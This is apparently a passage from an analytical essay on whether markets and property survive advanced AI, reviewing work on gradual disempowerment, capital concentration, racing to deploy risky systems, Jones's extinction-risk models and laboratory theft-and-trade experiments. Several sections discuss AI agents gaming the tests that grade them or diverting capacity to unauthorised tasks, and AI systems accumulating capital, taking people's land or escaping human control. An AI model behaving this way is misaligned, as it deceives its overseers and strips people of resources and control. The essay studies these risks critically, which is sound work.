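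One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn local tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all. In their model, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, N is the number of cafés, K is the number headquarters can track, and α is the fraction of the return a manager could get without headquarters. For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the return by about 12 if headquarters could track only ten cafés. If AI let it track all 100, a factor of about 1.2 would be enough.

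Some firms centralised long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research on single-shop American retailers, whose share of sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007.

This evidence covers only firms. Walmart's headquarters decides what each store stocks, but Walmart still buys from suppliers and competes with other chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say centralisation is limited because signals take time to travel, contracts cannot cover every event, and competition law can block mergers. But dispersed ownership might lose one of its advantages. A human café manager works harder when she owns the café, while an AI manager might work equally hard for any owner.

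*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) suggests in a footnote that a government could own all capital without centrally planning the economy, leaving AI entrepreneurs to compete, try out new products and respond to prices. This would be a market economy without capitalism, whereas a single planner would end both capitalism and the market.

### Trade among the people left out

If the machine economy has no use for a baker, a farmer and a barber, they might go on trading with one another, because they still have their skills and each still wants what the others offer. This is a good argument as far as labour is concerned, but they also need land, energy and somebody to protect them.

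Suppose the farmer rents a field and grows wheat worth 100 a year on it. If the operator of an AI data centre offers 200 a year for the same field, the farmer cannot match the offer even by handing over the whole harvest. The barber and the baker then have to look for food from other farmers, who may face the same offers. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials in this way, making necessities unaffordable even while total output rises.

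A farmer who owns the field is much better off, because the offer raises the land's value and the farmer can refuse it. But a tax on the land's market value could force a sale, and the baker loses a supplier whenever a farmer sells. The right to refuse also depends on a court or government that upholds the farmer's title.

For now, land is cheap enough that many groups could buy their own. Trammell and Patel calculate that the median price of an American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that around 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources and think this share may stay low for a long time, although they expect it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. A separate human economy might therefore last quite a while, at least for people who own land, but about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth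 to buy it with.

People in poorer countries would have less protection. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that the voters and tax revenues that could protect Americans from AI's effects are American. A baker in Malawi has no vote on how the United States spends the taxes it collects from AI companies. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries have been catching up partly because foreign equipment made their underused labour more productive, and that full automation would remove this advantage.

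### Wages as a source of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts its economic argument from estimates that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP and that labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. Labour's share may already be falling. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in American non-farm business has recently reached as much as 44 per cent, which would leave labour 56 per cent, though the change across the whole economy is smaller.

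People influence the economy even without organising, because firms want their money and need their labour. Firms therefore make things people like and have to offer acceptable pay and conditions. Strikes and boycotts work for the same reason. If AI does the work, people lose much of this influence. Competition between firms speeds up the loss, as in passive loss of control, and people have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take.

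People could lose economic influence while growing richer. If GDP rose from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share fell from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages would rise from 60 to 100, but workers would direct a much smaller part of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities.

Governments could replace the lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a government funded by AI profits no longer needs its citizens' taxes and has gained economic leverage over them. It compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and are less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is worrying but not decisive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

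The paper describes a plausible mechanism, but its figures cannot show how fast people would lose influence. They also do not show what happens if people lose their wages but own the machines.

### Owners who keep their share

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so returns fell and wages rose as capital accumulated. But if robots can do all the work, another robot remains useful however many there are. Capital's share of income then approaches 100 per cent, and inequality no longer corrects itself.

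Small differences in saving then have large effects. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 10 per cent a year on them. One reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow at 9 and 5 per cent a year. After a century the thriftier family is about 42 times as rich, and the other family cannot catch up by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and invested to maximise long-run growth. Their main remedy is a high, progressive and internationally coordinated tax on capital.

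Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that this conclusion follows from its premises, but lists several that the essay leaves unstated. The conclusion requires people to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and keep control of their decisions in a world of much more capable minds. It also requires others to respect private property indefinitely, even when somebody claims to own a galaxy.

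The assumption that people remain the main owners seems the weakest, because Trammell and Patel's own reasoning counts against it. If patient savers end up owning most of the capital, an AI system that owned property would be a strong candidate, since it wouldn't need to spend money on food, holidays or children. Mowshowitz finds it odd that their essay considers charitable trusts as growing owners of capital but not AI systems.

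Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep some political power even when nobody needs their labour, because the ability to cause destruction may remain widespread. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state might also respond to a dangerous population by tightening control.

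### Two ways for owners to lose out

Beren Millidge assumes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that AI develops peacefully and the rule of law survives. He compares human owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Most of the growth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to new owners.

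People today could try to avoid this by buying a share of everything, but no fund can buy into every new company, and some of the best may need little outside money. Managers also know more about a business than its shareholders do, so if AI systems manage companies, people might lose practical control well before they lose ownership.

Millidge argues that even small losses compound. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the original owners' share in each round of growth, the original owners keep half of it after 69 rounds. If newcomers capture 50 per cent, which Millidge thinks is closer to the historical rate, the original owners keep less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

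The historical comparison is incomplete, because the wealth that aristocrats lost to industrialists still belonged to people. Wealth would leave human hands only if AI systems could keep what they earned. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of their owners. He thinks they are more likely to arise through mistakes, hostile actors or a slow increase in autonomy.

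Borretti expects governments, not markets, to remove the owners. Once AI does all the work, shareholders contribute nothing the government needs, and in a war they might obstruct it by suing to keep their factories. In Olson's model, rulers limit how much they take so that their subjects keep working, but obedient AI systems would produce just as much after a change of owner. The government could therefore keep its tax base without protecting the owners.

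Borretti overstates how free the government would be. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile as robot factories become able to operate almost anywhere, so a government that seized them could lose new investment to its neighbours. That risk might restrain a government in peacetime, though probably less in a war for survival. Borretti finally argues that people in government would also lose control, because states that wait for human decisions would lose to states that let AI decide. This argument depends on intense military competition, which an agreement between the main powers could reduce.

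### Losing everything within the law

A more hopeful view is that AI systems will obey the law because they start out under it and because trading usually uses fewer resources than fighting. An AI system that helped seize people's property would also set a precedent that stronger AI systems could later use against it. On this view, even laws that AI systems enforced themselves would develop from human laws and keep many of the same protections.

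The concern about precedent is probably the strongest part of this argument, but it works only while AI systems are unsure who the next victim will be. If they could agree on a rule that exposed only people, the concern would no longer protect anyone. Such an agreement may be hard to reach among many AI systems with different abilities and interests, some of them no cleverer than a human.

But people might lose their property even if AI systems obeyed the law perfectly. A company can use manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying for favourable rules, all of which may be legal. Much more capable AI systems could do the same far better. If a baker borrows against the bakery on terms that no human could fully understand, and then misses a payment, a court that enforces the contract correctly will hand the bakery to the lender.

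English landowners once used Acts of Parliament to enclose common land that villagers had relied on. Parliament changed what the law protected without the legal system breaking down. Farming became more productive, and later generations grew much richer, but that did little for the villagers who lost their living.

People could also lose most of their share without any trickery. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of all capital and people control 99 per cent. If AI-controlled capital grows at a continuously compounded rate that is higher than that of human-controlled capital by a constant g, it reaches half of the total when e^(gt) = 99, or at t ≈ 4.6/g.

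| Growth gap per year | AI systems control half | AI systems control 90% | AI systems control 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 years | 679 years | 919 years |
| 5 percentage points | 92 years | 136 years | 184 years |
| 50 percentage points | 9 years | 14 years | 18 years |

Such a gap could open even if AI systems invested no better than people. If all capital earns 10 per cent a year and people spend half their returns while AI systems reinvest everything, the gap is 5 percentage points a year. At a return of 100 per cent, the same habits produce a gap of 50 points. Faster growth therefore shortens the time people have to react, unless they spend a smaller share of their returns.

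In both cases, people's capital has grown 99-fold by the time AI systems control half of all capital. That would probably leave people better off in goods that machines can make in any quantity, but the supply of land is fixed. Total capital has grown about 196-fold, and if land prices have kept pace, people's wealth buys only about half as much land as it did at the start. By the time AI systems control 99 per cent of capital, it buys about a hundredth as much.

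A yearly tax of 5 per cent on AI-controlled capital would close the gap in the slower case. In the faster case, the tax would have to be 50 per cent, and it would work only if the government could still collect it.

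## Models of whether profit-seeking avoids an irreversible loss

A government can tax AI-controlled capital only while people still run the government, so the outcome depends heavily on what companies do before people lose that control. Every company needs courts, customers and secure property to make a profit, so companies seem to have good reason not to build anything that could permanently destroy those things.

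No company owns the market system, so a company that destroyed it would lose only its own assets, and everyone else would lose the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. James Miller argues that the risk from superintelligence is an unusually bad kind of externality.

### From a noisy bakery to superintelligence

Miller criticises markets although he has an economics doctorate from the University of Chicago, wrote a free-market textbook, and thinks markets have made most people in rich countries richer than medieval kings. His argument starts with a bakery whose noise bothers the neighbours. The baker and a few neighbours can probably settle this themselves, perhaps with free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but a city government can measure the pollution and limit it.

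Governments are much worse at controlling pollution that spreads around the world, because they have to cooperate. Such pollution is harder still to control if the profits come now and the harm comes decades later, because voters rarely hold politicians responsible for such distant effects. People may also disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all. Miller thinks the risk from superintelligence combines all these difficulties with profits in the trillions of dollars.

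He concludes that competition could keep companies racing towards superintelligence even if everyone knew the danger and would give up a lot of wealth to reduce it. Rivals would overtake a company that slowed down, and an employer could replace a worker who quit. This reasoning fits workers better than chief executives, who direct billions of dollars and can't so easily say that their choices make no difference. How much a chief executive's choices matter depends on how close the company's rivals are.

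### Deploying now or waiting

Suppose a company has built an AI system that is safe with probability 0.95. If it is safe, deploying it earns 100. If it isn't, deploying it does irreversible damage that costs society 1,000. The expected value to society of deploying now is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

This is positive, so deploying now looks better than never deploying. But suppose one more period of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe. Waiting, then deploying only if the system is safe, would be worth 95 next period, or 85.5 today at a discount factor of 0.9. That is 40.5 more for society than deploying now.

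In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. An irreversible step gives up the chance to use what people learn later, so a planner should count that loss against going ahead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, mentions a similar result by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its costs are partly irreversible.

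The benefit of waiting comes from learning. If the company learned nothing in another period, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, and deploying at once would be better. But a test that caught only a tenth of dangerous systems and never failed a safe one would make waiting as good for society as deploying now.

The company's own calculation is different. Suppose it has assets of 200. A court can't make it pay more than that, however much damage it does. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its expected value from deploying now is

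0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85.

Without rivals, the company would still narrowly prefer to wait, because waiting is worth 85.5. But if a rival has a 50% chance of taking the market during the wait, the value of waiting falls to 42.75 and the company deploys.

| Who decides | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 45 | 85.5 |
| Company with assets of 200, no rival | 85 | 85.5 |
| Company with assets of 200, one rival | 85 | 42.75 |
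| Company that can pay 1,000, one rival | 45 | 42.75 |

In the last row, even a company that could pay for all the damage would deploy, so liability alone would not solve the problem. But it does make restraint much easier to achieve. The company that can pay in full would wait if it had at least a 53 per cent chance of keeping the market, while the company with assets of 200 would need a chance above 99 per cent.

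These figures also assume that a court survives to collect the money. After an irreversible loss of control, the company would lose its 200 because everyone would lose everything, whether the company or a rival had caused the disaster. If the rival's system is equally risky and the rival deploys it at once whenever it takes the market, the value of waiting falls by another 5, to 37.75. Companies have little reason to be more careful than their rivals if a disaster would ruin them all regardless of who caused it.

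Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, although he worries that they might become too powerful or even take over the world. The companies would also be tempted to cheat. If two companies agree to wait and then split the market evenly, each expects 42.75 from keeping the agreement and 85 from breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found the same weakness in voluntary agreements to limit automation. A government would probably have to enforce the agreement.

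### Whether prices keep AI agents at work

In the example above, a company chooses only when to deploy. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices would restrain AI agents that companies have already deployed.

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models many identical companies that each own some AI capacity. In each company, an AI agent splits the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. In a software company, the agent might write good code or game the tests that grade it. The company then hires workers, who combine their labour with the agent's useful work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

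The agent maximises the sum of two things: the profit the company can expect to keep, and a score from the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity raises the score by less than the one before. If the agent diverts anything, its best split satisfies the first-order condition

m × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting a little more capacity, where Πₐ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity and m is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep. The right side is what the agent gains in score, where b is the capacity already diverted, ψ is the weight on the score, and b₀ controls how quickly further gains shrink. The agent diverts more capacity when the right side is larger and returns capacity to useful work when the left side is larger.

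If all the agents divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI capacity more profitable at the margin, which raises Πₐ and draws some capacity back to useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. Workers bear part of its cost through lower wages. The effect depends on the agent giving some weight to profit, so it would not restrain an AI system indifferent to its owner's income.

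Shared risk weakens this discipline. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely the economy is to suffer a "common loss" that destroys part of its output. Pinter points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of AI agents harming outsiders. A higher risk of common loss lowers m, because profits might disappear, but it does not affect the agent's score. For example, a coding agent that games its tests today gets the credit even if a disaster later wipes out the company's income.

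### Two stable outcomes

If the risk is fixed, the model has one equilibrium, meaning one outcome in which every agent's choice is consistent with the others'. If the risk depends on what the agents do, there can be several. Agents who expect little diversion think their profits are safe and find useful work attractive, while those who expect a lot of diversion think they will lose their profits and find the score more attractive.

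Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output. The output and risk figures in the table follow from his equations.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss (1 = no diversion) | Chance of a common loss | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 0.99 | 14% | Yes |
| About 35% | 0.92 | 83% | No |
| About 87% | 0.66 | 99% | Yes |

The middle equilibrium is unstable because small errors in what agents expect would grow. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move between the other two.

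The weight on the score, ψ, is 0.023 in this example. If it rose above about 0.027, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear. Returning ψ to 0.023 would not remove the high-diversion equilibrium, which would disappear only below about 0.017. An economy with badly behaved agents might therefore need much better alignment to recover than it would have needed to avoid high diversion. This is the closest the model comes to a loss that is hard to undo, but people could still undo it by building better agents.

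### Too much investment or too little

In the one-industry version of the model, companies install too much AI capacity if agents divert some of it and the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong. When all companies expand together, they push up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion. More diversion exposes people to a greater chance of a common loss, and that greater chance leads agents to divert still more. Each company ignores these effects because it is too small to change wages or the shared risk. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

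With two industries, companies can also install too little in one of them. Suppose one industry makes consumer devices and the other makes software, and people want the two together. If the device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work on software then becomes more profitable, so the agents in the software industry divert less.

In Pinter's numerical case, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 per cent in the other. Expanding the low-diversion industry reduces total diversion and makes people better off. A charge on AI capacity therefore helps if it falls on the high-diversion industry, does harm if it falls on the other, and helps overall if it falls equally on both. The benefit from expanding an industry is an exception that disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other, so it is weak evidence that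 a real industry needs more AI.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make gaming the score less attractive. More checking doesn't always help, because useful production expands and raises wages, which partly offsets the gain. But if companies start from the mix of AI capacity and checking they prefer, moving a little money from capacity to checking makes people better off.

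Pinter finds that diversion can fall as AI takes over human work, even though price discipline, which operates partly through wages, weakens. In one example, the share of tasks that need people falls from 65 to 55 per cent while AI capacity stays fixed. Useful AI work becomes more valuable, and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Wages fall by about 11 per cent. Companies would probably respond by installing more AI, which could cancel the reduction in diversion.

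### Parameters from language models, and a loss that leaves markets standing

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, so Pinter collected three assessments from each of four language models, labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The assessments covered a hypothetical population of 10,000 software companies over one year. The central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Each set of central answers gives a single equilibrium.

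These numbers provide little evidence about real economies. The low diversion is largely an input, because Pinter asked most of the AI models how much agents would divert without shared risk, then calculated how much that risk would add. The AI models were also assessing systems like themselves, and Pinter couldn't verify their exact versions. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply chances of about 68 and 83 per cent that a common loss occurs. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the economic model from data on actual diversion.

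A more basic limit is that the common loss in the model doesn't irreversibly take control away from people. If the economy loses 20 per cent of its output, workers and owners each keep the same fraction of their income. They are poorer, but owners still have their companies, workers still get paid, people still make decisions, and nobody has permanently lost access to courts or customers.

In a version with many periods, the loss makes the economy safer for a while. A 20 per cent loss of income cuts the next period's AI capacity by 20 per cent. Useful AI becomes scarcer, agents divert less, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. Savings then rebuild the capacity, and the risk rises again. The economy would not recover this way from an irreversible loss of control, because people would no longer decide what to save or build.

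Making the common loss total wouldn't fix this. In Pinter's model, people's satisfaction is the logarithm of their consumption, so it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of losing everything would then outweigh every possible gain. Modeling permanent loss requires a finite value for what people lose.

### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this by giving death a value of zero and life a positive value. *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of its two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

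v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for the United States today, because policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent a year, the right side is 10, so society should continue until v rises from 6 to 10.

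How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v rises slowly. Society would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction can't rise above a certain level, and society would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the right side is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

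The second model has a single risk, which people face when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| γ | 10% annual growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of good as the lives at stake. This result depends on the strong assumption that AI halves ordinary death rates.

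All of this describes what a planner should choose for everyone. The blog post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" Companies decide separately, so the answer may be very different for them.

Jones's equation suggests that a company's owners could have strong selfish reasons for caution. If γ is 2, v is about 700 for an owner who consumes a hundred times the American average, so the owner's consumption would have to grow by about 700 per cent a year to justify a 1 per cent annual risk of death. If γ is 1, growth of about 11 per cent would be enough. But this calculation assumes the owner can remove the risk by refusing to take it. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the cautious owner faces much the same danger and gives up the profit.

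Jones also leaves out the option of delaying AI while people make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that a pause is optimal in some cases in the corrected version. This fits the earlier example, in which waiting is worthwhile if people learn something useful in the meantime.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

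In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In the model, the best level of spending also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

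Jones is uncertain about these inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, meaning any spending would be wasted. These were mostly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

A company would spend much less than this. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case is worth about three dollars to society, so a company that bears less than a third of the loss would not spend even that dollar. The company in the earlier example bears a fifth of the loss (200 out of 1,000). Jones doesn't calculate what AI companies would choose, but he writes that their actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

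Governments may also spend too little. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) published comment on Jones's paper, looks at American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of a deadly collision over ten years by 12 in a million. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. Her estimate is rough, but it suggests that governments don't treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or that voters struggle to judge small risks. Countries can also rely on others to pay. With AI, a country might even increase the risk strategically while the burden of restraint falls on others.

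Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other doubts in his discussion slides on Jones's two papers. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Lashkari replies that the pandemic's deaths and costs were much better defined than those of AI. He also questions surveys of AI experts as a source of risk estimates, and asks how to separate spending on safety from decisions about the pace of AI development. The last point seems especially important, because safety spending would achieve little if the main way to reduce the risk were to slow development.

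Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that slowing down is the only known way to reduce the risk, and that people won't do it because AI is too valuable. He finds some comfort in this, because people who value a superintelligence that much have no reason to threaten it, so it has no need to kill them in self-defence. This is a reasonable reply to fears of a pre-emptive attack, but it doesn't address the risk of an AI system taking people's land and energy for its own use, or of people handing over control because the system is so useful.

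The risk Jones models also differs from loss of control. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, he says that one of his two worst cases is a person using an AI-engineered virus to kill everyone. That would end the market economy without any AI system escaping human control. Lashkari points out that a catastrophe might also leave people alive but without work or power. Jones's models set the value of death at zero, but they don't specify a value for a life in which people are comfortable and no longer own or decide anything.

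## Experiments on trade where theft is possible

The models so far assume that people and AI systems choose their best move. Economists can test this assumption for people by paying volunteers to play a game in which they can produce, trade or steal goods, with no court to turn to.

### Red items, blue items and no rules

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, ran a trading game in which theft was possible. Wilson (2015) describes the rules in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*. Eight people at computers each have a field and a house on the screen. The fields produce red and blue items for the first ten seconds of each period. When the period ends about a minute and a half later, everyone earns cash for the items in their own house.

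Half the participants are better at making red items and the other half at making blue ones. Working alone, a participant who is better at red can earn 30 cents a period, and one who is better at blue can earn 26 cents. If the two specialise and trade at the competitive price, they earn 90 and 80 cents, roughly triple what they could earn alone.

The instructions don't mention trade or theft. Participants have to discover that they can drag items into other people's houses and that they can drag items out. There is no penalty for taking items, although everyone sees a report of it in red on the screen. Participants can discuss the game in a chat room. They start in pairs, which merge without warning into groups of four and then into one group of eight.

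In an earlier version, the software made theft impossible. Even then, about half of the pairs never discovered that they could trade, while groups of four always did. Wilson said in *The Property Species*, a podcast interview about his book of that name, that "all hell breaks loose" when theft is possible. He recalled that participants settled whose items were whose in only about one session in six, or perhaps one in eight. The other sessions had a lot of theft and poverty.

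This is surprising, because honest trade paid so well. Suppose a red specialist could once take everything a pair produced, worth 170 cents, but would then earn only 30 cents a period because nobody would trade with a thief. In Thompson's monopoly game, trading would then be better for anyone who values the next period at 57 per cent or more of the present one. A session lasted 67 minutes, or roughly forty periods, so impatience was probably not the main problem. Trade could have been self-enforcing, but most groups didn't achieve this.

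### How some groups stopped stealing

According to Kimbrough and colleagues, property emerged in groups that organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, and persuaded their members that everyone would be better off without theft. The members also had to show by their actions that they meant it, which was often difficult. In one session, a participant proposed that each of them make one colour and split the result. The other replied that they had been doing that until the first participant started stealing.

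Persuasion sometimes failed completely. One participant kept taking items while three others explained how much everybody was losing and offered to supply whatever the thief needed. The thief told them to calm down because it was only a game. In another experiment, a group agreed to steal only from its one persistent thief. Wilson reports that the plan worked because the others did not steal from one another.

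Kimbrough and colleagues also gave participants optional ways to protect their own goods, which on average made things worse. In the interview, Wilson explained that participants who could shut out thieves tended to shut out everybody, so they suffered less theft but stopped specialising and trading.

This supports the premise that markets need somebody to enforce property rights. If courts disappeared and people had to guard their own goods, trade could collapse even where most people were honest. But the few successful groups show that eight people can trade without a court when they can all see who took what.

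### Theft as a way to deliver goods

The results were very different when all eight people were together from the start of the game. Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, found that participants in five of six sessions invented a convention of "mutual taking". One participant proposed that under this convention the fields would be open to everyone, but nobody would take anything from a house.

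Under this rule, a red specialist could move the red items she wanted to keep into her house and leave the rest in her field for blue specialists to collect. She would collect blue items from their fields in return. Taking from a field was now part of the trade, so the group presumably had fewer quarrels to settle.

Participants established property in about one session in six in one experiment and five in six in the other. There were too few sessions for either figure to be a reliable estimate of how often people would establish property without courts. But the difference suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether somebody thinks of a workable rule early.

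Kimbrough also had simple software agents play the game. They returned favours and kept any change in behaviour that raised their earnings. He had adjusted them to match how people behaved when property was secure, but they failed to predict what people did when theft was possible. People had invented mutual taking, a convention that made property work but that Kimbrough had not thought of when he designed the agents, so the original agents could not have shown that property would emerge. When he added mutual taking to their options, they adopted it and behaved like people again.

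### Claims to things that somebody else could reach

In the red and blue game, participants mostly defended things they already had. Capitalism also needs people to respect claims to things out of the owner's reach. Wilson describes an experiment, based on the history of whaling, that comes closer to testing this.

Up to six participants chase white circles around a screen. Each circle is worth 60 cents or a dollar, depending on the version. If n people catch the same circle, each receives 1/n² of its value. Two people who catch the same dollar circle get 25 cents each, and the other 50 cents are lost, so the group earns more if its members agree on who may chase which circles.

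The legal scholar Robert Ellickson had found that whalers used different rules for different whales. A crew owned a right whale, which was slow and docile, only while a line connected it to their boat. For sperm whales, which fought and dived, American crews respected the claim of whoever had first put a marked harpoon in the whale, even if it then got away. In the experiment, participants could buy ordinary lines, or pay twice as much for coloured lines that marked a circle as theirs.

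Groups willing to cooperate readily adopted the first rule for slow circles. They did not reliably adopt the second, even when the circles became faster and a first strike succeeded only a quarter of the time. Wilson's explanation is that losing something you hold hurts more than losing something you expected to get, so other people sympathise with it more easily.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that capitalism could survive on shared customs alone. The experiment suggests that, without a court, people would more readily respect a baker's ownership of the loaf in his hands than a share certificate, a bank loan or a title to a distant mine. The loaf resembles a whale on the line, while the other claims are more like a harpoon mark on a whale that has swum away. Real whaling crews did eventually respect such marks, but they had years to develop the custom, whereas the participants had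 only a single session.

People may respect property even less when the goods can be copied. Wilson cites an experiment in which participants could resell something another person had produced without depriving its creator of it. Nothing enforced the creator's claim. Only one participant objected to the reselling, and nobody used any form of the word "steal" in more than 5,000 words of chat. Much of an AI company's value consists of software and model files, which can also be copied.

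### Habits that participants brought with them

In the other experiments, participants often used such words. Across four studies, 480 people in 60 sessions wrote "steal" and its variants 397 times in about 175,000 words, roughly 50 times the rate Wilson calculated from a large collection of American English. The instructions never described dragging a coloured item across a screen as stealing. Wilson concludes that property begins as a shared moral custom, and that governments later turn it into legal rights.

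The participants had learned that custom in a world with police and courts, so the experiments can't show that it would develop from nothing. Wilson accepts that he has not recreated the origin of property. In a study by the economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors, people from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were less likely to steal at the start and put more of their resources into production. People from countries with better political institutions were more willing to support compulsory taxes to protect property. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that the institutions participants live under affect how they behave in the laboratory.

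Experience in the laboratory can also change people's habits. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed participants in three virtual villages that needed to import a good from abroad. Those who had first lived with unenforced property were worse at specialising and at building long-distance trade. People who had just lost their courts might therefore do better at first than these experiments suggest, because they would still have their old habits, and worse later as those habits faded. But Wilson points out that his participants were strangers, which made cooperation harder than it would be among families and neighbours.

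Language models learn from human writing, so an AI system might well pick up the same habit of calling such acts theft. It might still steal if nobody could punish it. In the interview, Wilson distinguished property from the way animals guard things. One dog may leave another's bone alone because it fears a bite, but no dog tells another "that is yours". An AI system that respected human property only out of fear would be like that dog, and people's property would be safe only as long as they could punish the system for taking it.

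### Thieves who were roughly equal

In both the red and blue game and the whaling game, any participant could steal from any other, so a thief could be robbed in turn. This allowed one group in the whaling game to agree to rob only its persistent thief. The same agreement would not work against the strongest party in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, because weaker parties cannot take anything from it.

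The red and blue game also protected people in two ways. First, a thief could take the items in a field but could not take the field or stop its owner producing more in the next period. Nobody could therefore remove people and use their land, as the AI does in the earlier extension of Thompson's game. Second, red specialists needed blue specialists. Somebody who could make both colours efficiently would have had much less reason to keep the others productive.

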